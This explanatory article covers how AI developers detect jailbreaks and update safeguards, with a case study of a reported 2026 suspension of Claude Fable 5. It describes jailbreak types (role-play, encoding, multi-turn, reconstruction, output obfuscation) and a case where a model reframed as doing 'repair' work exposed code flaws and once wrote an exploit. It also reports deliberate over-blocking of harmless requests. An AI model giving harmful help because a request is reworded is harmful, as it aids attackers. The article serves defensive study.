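# Jailbreaks and safeguard updates: how AI defences are kept current, and why older models fall behind

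## What are jailbreaks and safeguards, and what can be changed after release?

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are computer programs that respond to written instructions (prompts) with text, code or actions on a computer. Their training material is so broad that a model able to tutor a chemistry student may also be able to help someone make a chemical weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model meant to stop people from misusing it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should have blocked. When a new jailbreak is discovered, the developer can respond with a safeguard update, which is any change to a safeguard after release, such as a retrained filter or a new version of the model. Some updates need only a changed setting, while others need a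 new round of training, depending largely on where the safeguard sits.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker rewrites a harmful request P, which the model would refuse, using some transformation T. The model answers the rewritten request T(P) with a response R. A judge, usually a person or another model, then compares R with P, and the jailbreak has succeeded if R provides what the attacker asked for in P. The judge has to use the original request because rewriting can distort it so much that the model answers a different question. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave its human labellers a similar rule. An answer counted as a jailbreak if it supplied usable instructions, even after an opening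 apology, but not if it opened with "Sure" and supplied nothing of substance.

Many jailbreaks are narrow and obtain only one kind of harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares it to "a reusable key". The difference matters because serious misuse tends to take many questions. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a single toxic answer from a method that repeatedly yields accurate harmful information.

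Studies define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as success on a majority of target requests, but the paper's own tests looked for attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions in reasonable detail. A technique that works on 60% of requests would meet only the majority definition, so counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies are not directly comparable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes minor jailbreaks, which obtain only material that the company was blocking as a precaution.

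Most techniques belong to a few broad types:

- Role-play and framing wrap the request in a story, a persona or a claim of authority, so that the harmful answer looks like part of a legitimate task.
- Disguised text puts the request into a code, another language or an image, in a form that the safeguards may not recognise.
- Long conversations lead the model towards the harmful answer over many turns, none of which need look alarming alone.
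- Automated search uses a program, often a second language model, to generate variants of a prompt and keep the ones that come closest to working.

Attackers combine jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations. They reworded the published prompts before using them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of any widely shared prompt. A blocklist of known prompts is a weak defence because the underlying trick still works when the prompt is reworded.

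All of their attacks were static, meaning that the attacker sets the prompts in advance and doesn't change them in response to the model's answers. The attacker revises an adaptive attack based on how the model or its safeguards respond. This takes more resources to run but tests the safeguards more rigorously.

### The layers of protection and how developers update them

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several. If one misses an attack, another may still catch it. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe this strategy as defence in depth. Some of these safeguards are much easier to change than others once the model is in use.

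The first safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Typically, people rate the model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. Developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them. The resulting behaviour is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers can't replace this behaviour as a separate component, so they update it by training the model further, which in effect produces a new version.

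Updating refusal training also means testing the model again, because the same parameters produce all of its other behaviour. Even a small change can have wide effects. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Each model also needs its own round of training, which takes computing power, expertise and data, according to Xu and colleagues. However, refusal training adds very little computation to each answer.

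Safety classifiers are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check the requests a model receives, the answers it writes, or both. Cunningham and colleagues favour a design that checks the request, then keeps checking the answer alongside the request as the model writes it, because a coded answer can look harmless on its own. To update this safeguard, the developer trains and tests a new classifier, then replaces the old one without changing the model.

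The same separation lets a classifier move between models. Xu and colleagues catalogued eight filters that work before or after the model, all of which carry over to other models, and seven methods that retrain the model, none of which do. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this when they compared two classifier systems guarding different Claude models. They argued that the difference between the models mattered little because the strength of the whole system depends mostly on the classifier. A developer can also make smaller changes without training anything, such as adjusting how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it, or rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) recommends defences at this level partly because they are practical to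 update as attacks change.

Detectors that read the model's internal signals fall between refusal training and separate classifiers. As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers known as activations. A linear probe, the simplest such detector, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

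p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

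Developers have to fit a separate probe to each model they want to guard, because a probe's weights refer to positions in one model's activations, and the same positions mean something different in another model. Timm and colleagues recommend such detectors but note that these need calibration and validation. Cunningham and colleagues built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier, and the system blocks an exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic could retrain the classifier and use it with other models, but each of those models would need a new probe.

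Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. Developers search usage logs for patterns of misuse that no single exchange reveals, and can then close the accounts involved. An update may only require a new search pattern, which staff can also run on older records to find people who used a jailbreak before the company knew about it. The weakness is that users already have the answers by the time developers detect the pattern.

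The outermost layer limits who gets access. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A developer can change which customers have access without training the model, although checking who they are can be laborious. Who has access also affects how strict the other layers must be. In a later post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic said it expects Fable 5 to block activities such as penetration testing, which security professionals do every day, until the company has better ways of restricting them to people it can trust.

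### Missed attacks and false positives

Two numbers measure how well a safeguard works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

An invented example shows how the two are connected. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts and 9,900 are harmless. A classifier gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks those at or above a cutoff. Suppose also that the model answers every jailbreak attempt the classifier misses.

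| Cutoff | Attacks that succeed (of 100) | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 4 | 4% | 99 | 1% |
| 40 | 1 | 1% | 495 | 5% |

Tightening the classifier means lowering its cutoff. This reduces the attack success rate but raises the false positive rate, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A nurse asking about a lethal dose may score as high as a poisoner who words the question carefully, so no cutoff would block the poisoner and allow the nurse. The tradeoff also gets worse as the cutoff falls. Lowering it from 60 to 40 stops three more attacks but blocks 396 more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate affects many people. At a cutoff of 60, the classifier blocks 96 attacks and 99 harmless requests, so more than half of the requests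 it blocks are harmless.

Leaving the cutoff high also carries a risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. This is one reason account monitoring matters even when the classifier is good.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this range of requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin larger than in any earlier launch, accepting that the extra refusals would frustrate users.

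Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier, which separates the scores more cleanly, can reduce both. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its previous one in both respects. Red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, found 0.0187 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts in the older system and 0.0051 in the newer. The share of ordinary traffic refused also fell, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Retraining does not always reduce both errors, however. The classifier that Anthropic retrained for Fable 5 in June 2026 blocked a newly reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. An attack success rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, because a classifier that blocked every request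 would have an attack success rate of zero.

### Hosted, open-weight, legacy and retired models

All of these layers are available only for a hosted model, one that runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner. Users send requests over the internet, and every request passes through the safeguards the host currently has in place, so an update can reach everyone at once.

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models. The download includes the effects of refusal training because they are part of the parameters. It does not include the developer's classifiers, account monitoring or access limits. Whoever runs the copy can set up their own, but someone intent on misuse has no reason to. The developer can publish a safer version, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety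 Report 2026* that the developer cannot guarantee users will adopt it, and that copies of the original can persist elsewhere after it is removed.

Users can also train the refusals away. Developers have tried to make models resist harmful modification with "unlearning" methods, but the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues cites research that reversed such methods with fewer than 100 training examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better, but developers have to do this before release.

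Hosted models can also be grouped by age. A current model is one that its developer recommends. A legacy model is still available, but its developer recommends a newer one, and a retired model is one that its developer has withdrawn from general service. Companies label these stages differently. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page splits the legacy stage in two. A "legacy" model "will no longer receive updates", while a "deprecated" one also has a recommended replacement and a retirement date. AWS's *Model lifecycle* page, which covers the models Amazon rents out through its Bedrock service, lists only "Active", "Legacy" and "End-of-Life".

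Anthropic's definition does not specify whether "updates" includes the classifiers around a model as well as the model itself. This matters because a company can stop training a model and still place a newer classifier in front of it. Cloud partners also set their own retirement dates, so they may still offer a model that its developer has withdrawn from its own service.

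## How is a newly found jailbreak turned into a safeguard update?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by December users were posting jailbreaks for it. The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which told the model to play a character with no rules, became the best known. A typical one was a few hundred words long, and anyone could copy it and add a forbidden question. People kept sharing these prompts for months while OpenAI changed its models, so they provide an early record of what a safeguard update stops and misses.

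### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' tags. They then used a program to sort the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". The original DAN cluster appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October.

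Nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. Five prompts worked in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested the prompts from the 11 largest clusters on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

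The November version seems to have recognised the jailbreak prompts themselves, because it refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum was placed inside one of the blocked prompts. Asking the forbidden questions without a jailbreak got an answer 41.6% of the time, because many of them concerned subjects on which the model had few restrictions, such as political lobbying. Adding a well-known jailbreak therefore made an answer less likely. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

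Rewording undid much of this protection. When another language model paraphrased the prompts, their average success rate rose from 10.3% to as much as 37.6%. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The safeguard apparently recognised the prompts' wording rather than the technique behind them, so it had the same weakness as a blocklist. To last, an update has to cover the technique as well as the reported text.

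### From discovery to release

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, supplies a safety classifier that screens AI traffic for customers such as banks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates the classifier. Studies by Anthropic and university researchers show how others handle some of the same steps.

To start an update, Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, their own red-teaming exercises, research papers and security forums. They write a description of each technique and assemble at least 30 examples. Software also looks for subjects missing from the classifier's training data. It measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples, and alerts staff once at least 30 unusually different conversations form a cluster. Public forums reveal only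 some attacks, and sometimes late. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to repost their prompts, and one cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

The developer then reproduces the attack, which also shows what needs fixing. In Anthropic's tests for *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because the fault let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had already flagged the answer.

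Reproducing a jailbreak should also show whether it works on other requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) automates this check with a method called active monitoring. When a model gives a harmful answer, a second model separates the jailbreak wording from the harmful question in the prompt. The system then inserts ten other questions into the same wording, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system records a universal jailbreak, so wording that only produces the original answer does not count.

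Next, a language model writes hundreds or thousands of variants that use the same technique with different wording and requests. The training data must also include harmless requests in the same style, or the classifier may learn to block the style itself, as GPT-3.5 apparently did with its sums. Sangfor makes about half of each batch harmless. The developer then retrains the classifier on the enlarged collection.

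Developers test the retrained classifier on material it has not seen. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Testing on harmless traffic is just as important, as Anthropic found when its retrained Fable 5 classifier blocked more innocent coding requests. Developers can check for this with a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores live requests but does not act on them, so that staff can count what it would have blocked. Anthropic ran its system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way throughout December 2025.

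If the results are good enough, the developer deploys the new classifier and watches for attacks that still get through and harmless requests that it now blocks. Both become examples for the next update.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn mostly from artificial examples, because real attacks are slow to collect and a new kind of misuse may have few examples. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. The chemical weapons version lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden.

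Sharma and colleagues turn the list into training data. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate or paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them using known jailbreak techniques, often combining several changes. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Finally, the researchers add ordinary harmless conversations obtained from contractors rather than from Claude's users.

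Their 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier has to decide while the model is still writing, so it estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

L = λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y, and it is summed over every token. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. During training the researchers gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far, because a live system cannot undo its decision to cut off an answer.

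When Anthropic wants to cover another danger, staff can edit the list, generate new examples and train again. The researchers did this during the study. Their first classifiers used a list covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the next set, they wrote a chemical weapons list with a much longer harmless section, one of several changes that reduced false positives. These new classifiers produced the 4.4% attack success rate mentioned earlier. The 5,681 attacks in that test used techniques and text changes that the researchers had left out of the training examples. The result is good evidence that training on many variants protects against some unfamiliar ones, although all of the attacks were static.

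More training examples do not help when a classifier lacks the evidence it needs. Anthropic's later red-teaming revealed two such weaknesses. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model put them together. Output obfuscation makes the model answer in substitute terms, such as calling chemicals food flavourings, which gets past a classifier that checks only the answer.

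This is why Cunningham and colleagues moved to checking the answer alongside the request. They found that an ordinary request classifier could do this with no special training. Red-teamers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, and found two in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four, so the drop could partly be luck. But attacks that got answers to all eight test questions also took longer to find, with an average of 27 hours in the older design and 100 hours for the only one in the new design.

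The same paper describes how to train the internal probe that Anthropic later added. A harmful answer often opens with harmless sentences, and a simple training rule would penalise the probe for treating them as harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block. Without both changes, more attacks got through.

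Even so, expert red-teamers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version that used two classifiers in sequence, though doing so took automated tools and considerable effort.

### Learning from a single example

After an attack gets through, the developer may have only one or two examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much so few examples can improve a defence. Their premise was that no defence stops every attack, so developers should also become good at reacting to those that succeed.

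The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak, including gradual conversations and requests in code, against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. A separate classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, screened the requests. The researchers gave the defence between one and 25 successful examples of each kind of attack. Another language model then made 1,000 attempts at writing similar attacks with different harmful aims, a step the researchers call proliferation. They tested the defence on new attacks of the same kind, then on altered ones, such as an attack rewritten in a different code.

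They compared five ways of using the examples, and retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered ones. Another method had a language model write text-matching patterns to filter out the attacks. It cut success more than fifteenfold on the original kinds, but lost much more of its effect when the attacks changed. Shen and colleagues had found the same weakness in OpenAI's safeguard a year earlier.

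Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the one example, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both tests. With the full 1,000 attempts to generate variants, about 1.3% succeeded.

Some variants were useless, and some could make the classifier worse. In one case, an attack meant to ask for a bomb became a request for a household device to warn the neighbours in an emergency. If a developer labels such a request as an attack, the classifier learns to block something harmless. The retrained classifier still refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the test slightly understates the increase because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

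The experiment also assumed that the developer notices successful attacks soon after they happen. Peng and colleagues point out that a quick update helps most when misuse takes many exchanges, because the developer can block the attack before it does much harm. If a single answer can cause great damage, the update comes too late. The researchers also planned the altered attacks beforehand, so the 93.6% does not measure how well the updated classifier withstands people probing it.

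### How fast a classifier goes out of date

A developer could wait for reports of new attacks or retrain on a fixed schedule. To compare a fixed classifier with one that is updated regularly, Piet and colleagues reconstructed ten months of jailbreaking, from February to December 2023. Their collection has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from prompts that Shen's team had gathered, which Piet's team relabelled by hand because many were stories written for a single purpose. Another 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked. The researchers used the votes to estimate which prompts people would have tried each day.

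A classifier trained on the first month and never retrained missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week would normally require people to label the new requests, but the researchers tried having the classifier label them instead. Each week, the current version marked every new request as harmful or harmless, and the researchers added those labels to the training data for the next version.

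| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining afterwards | False positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1% | 95.8% |
| One month | Weekly, human labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3% | 95.6% |

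When the classifier started with a month of human labels, its own labels were as good as human ones. When it started with only a week, they were clearly worse, and monthly retraining was barely better than not retraining. Its errors probably compound, because when it misses an attack, it labels the attack harmless, and the next version learns from that error. In a design that saved compute by retraining only the last part of the classifier, the self-made labels lowered detection to 95.6%, from 96.4% with no retraining, at a false positive rate of 1%.

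The good results depend on attacks changing slowly, as they did in this collection. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the voting site were copies of 76 templates with different questions inserted, so a template the classifier had learned to recognise would appear again many times. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier and did not try to evade it. The classifier would have far less to learn from if attackers reworded every attempt.

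To test an abrupt change in jailbreaks, the researchers used two programs, GCG and AutoDAN, to generate attacks unlike any in the collection. Among those that obtained harmful answers, the weekly-updated classifier caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. Active monitoring caught 79% and 51%, because it checks what a jailbreak makes a model do rather than how it is worded. But it raises too many false alarms to label training data without human review, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new techniques for an analyst.

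### A classifier that updates itself in production

Sangfor has used a largely automated version of the update procedure on live traffic since April 2026. Before that, its staff needed 40 to 90 hours to add protection against one new threat, and covered three or four a month. According to Ming and colleagues, the automated system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

Those two hours are spent confirming the threat and preparing the examples. Language models then take about five hours to write some 4,000 training examples. For a new jailbreak technique, they work out rules for rewriting requests in the new form, such as how to turn modern Chinese into a classical style, and apply them to a stock of already labelled harmful and harmless requests. For a new harmful subject, such as help with illegal gambling, they write both harmful and innocent requests on that subject,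 so that the classifier cannot succeed just by recognising the topic.

Checking takes another three hours. Software rejects examples with wrong labels, which guards against the kind of faulty variant that Peng's team encountered. The current classifier then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong at least once or classifies with low confidence, plus a smaller number of easy ones. This selection matters because the same classifier can miss some harmful requests and block other, harmless ones. At the start, Sangfor's classifier caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests but blocked 67% of harmless requests that involved role-play. Training on the hard examples alone gave results 8 to 9 points worse than training with some easy ones included.

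After about six hours of training, an automatic rule decides whether to release the new version. It uses the F1 score, which counts both kinds of error:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks caught, FP is the number of harmless requests blocked, and FN is the number of attacks missed. The new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system starts again with fresh examples. Otherwise, the system runs an extra round of training on the mistakes, which adds about eight hours.

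Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The researchers followed six of them closely, and the final version scored above 96 on all six. Those tests came from Sangfor's own traffic, so the researchers also rebuilt three published attacks that used the same techniques, and the classifier scored between 92 and 97. This confirms that what it had learned about the techniques applied beyond the company's examples. The tests did not measure how the classifier would handle a technique that nobody had yet brought to the system.

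Retraining can also weaken protection against older attacks, because the new examples change the same parameters that store what the classifier learned earlier. Sangfor guards against this by starting each version from the original untrained classifier and including the examples kept from every previous round. This largely worked, as the score on classical Chinese attacks was 96.7 when the system first learned them and 96.2 five versions later. The score on one of six public benchmarks fell from 78.2 to 73.8 over two updates, then recovered to 76.8. The release rule could miss a slow decline because it compares each version only with the one before, so a classifier could lose 4 points on an old threat at every update and still pass each time.

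The system failed against only one threat, an attack in a language with little training material. The models that write the examples were also weak in that language, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts. The system also handles only single requests or exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks that build up over a long conversation. Ming's team kept people in charge of confirming each threat because an attacker who could trigger updates freely might use misleading examples to train the system incorrectly.

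Some of these problems come from retraining itself, which *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids. The system keeps a searchable library of known jailbreaks, harmful answers and summaries of new research, and checks each request and answer against it. If an attack passes the check on requests but is caught by the check on answers, the system adds it to the library. Starting with an empty library, the system raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. The tests used three older models with weak protection of their own, including GPT-3.5. An attack that gets past both checks isn't added this way, so the library won't cover it until the same technique appears in a public dataset or research paper.

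## Why was Claude Fable 5 suspended in June 2026, and what was changed?

Developers can usually update a safeguard while people keep using the model, but Claude Fable 5 was an exception. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and within two days researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model, which barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably identify them, so it withdrew the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Much of the dispute in between was about the severity of the jailbreak, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

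### From release to suspension

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic wanted to sell the model widely with its dangerous abilities blocked, and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this in the month before launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red-teaming by its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days.

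*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak they had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

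Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

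The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

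### What the bypass obtained

The Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 software containing known vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) attributes this account to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the patches to learn where the flaws are. The researchers also manually turned the model's output into scripts for testing the patches.

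In its first statement, Anthropic described the results as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That is a more serious lapse, because Anthropic intends its classifiers to stop Fable 5 from generating exploits.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

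Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though outside security specialists also said that other models could do this kind of work. The comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were relatively simple. It doesn't establish what the same technique would have obtained from Fable 5 on harder code, where a stronger model's advantage would mainly appear. Kahn notes that the jailbreak, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is linking several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without human help.

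### Was the suspension proportionate?

The government made its case mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened if the company had fixed the jailbreak or paused access.

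Fortune (2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the controls. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had recently given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered a decision that parts of the government already favoured.

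In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the legal argument for the government. On this argument, export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and they are meant to govern technology such as an advanced AI model with both civilian and military uses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that it relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy.

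Security specialists mostly thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She argued that defenders need to ask a model to fix bugs and test the patches, so the behaviour was useful and not a failure of the safeguards. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away would hurt defenders. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls.

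The comparison with GPT-5.5 does not fully address the officials' concern that a jailbroken Fable 5 might do things GPT-5.5 could not. If the bypass had given users access to those abilities, treating the two models differently would have made sense. The public evidence suggests it did not, which makes a worldwide shutdown look excessive. But most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic or a reviewer it chose.

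CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, called the jailbreak's severity "contested" and put much of the blame on the lack of a process for assessing it. It recommended that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, handle such reports together. They would reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk, steps for which a 90-minute deadline left no time. Possible responses would include fixing the fault, restricting the model to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access.

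### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

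By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. In early July, Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers use, which make it easier to follow what the new classifier changed. "Dual use" means the same work can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
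| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, although some false positives occur |

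The safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work. It also helps stop some jailbreaks. Suppose the hypothetical classifier described earlier gives a harmful request a score of 70, and an attacker's rewording lowers the score to 55. A cutoff of 60 would let the reworded request through, while a cutoff of 40 would still block it.

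Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they go past this margin. A minor jailbreak stays inside the margin or goes only slightly beyond it, a narrow harmful one provides a specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one provides a whole class of it. Anthropic rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, including Amazon's. The exploit demonstration makes that rating less clear-cut, because exploit development is on Anthropic's high-risk list. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case for the safeguards.

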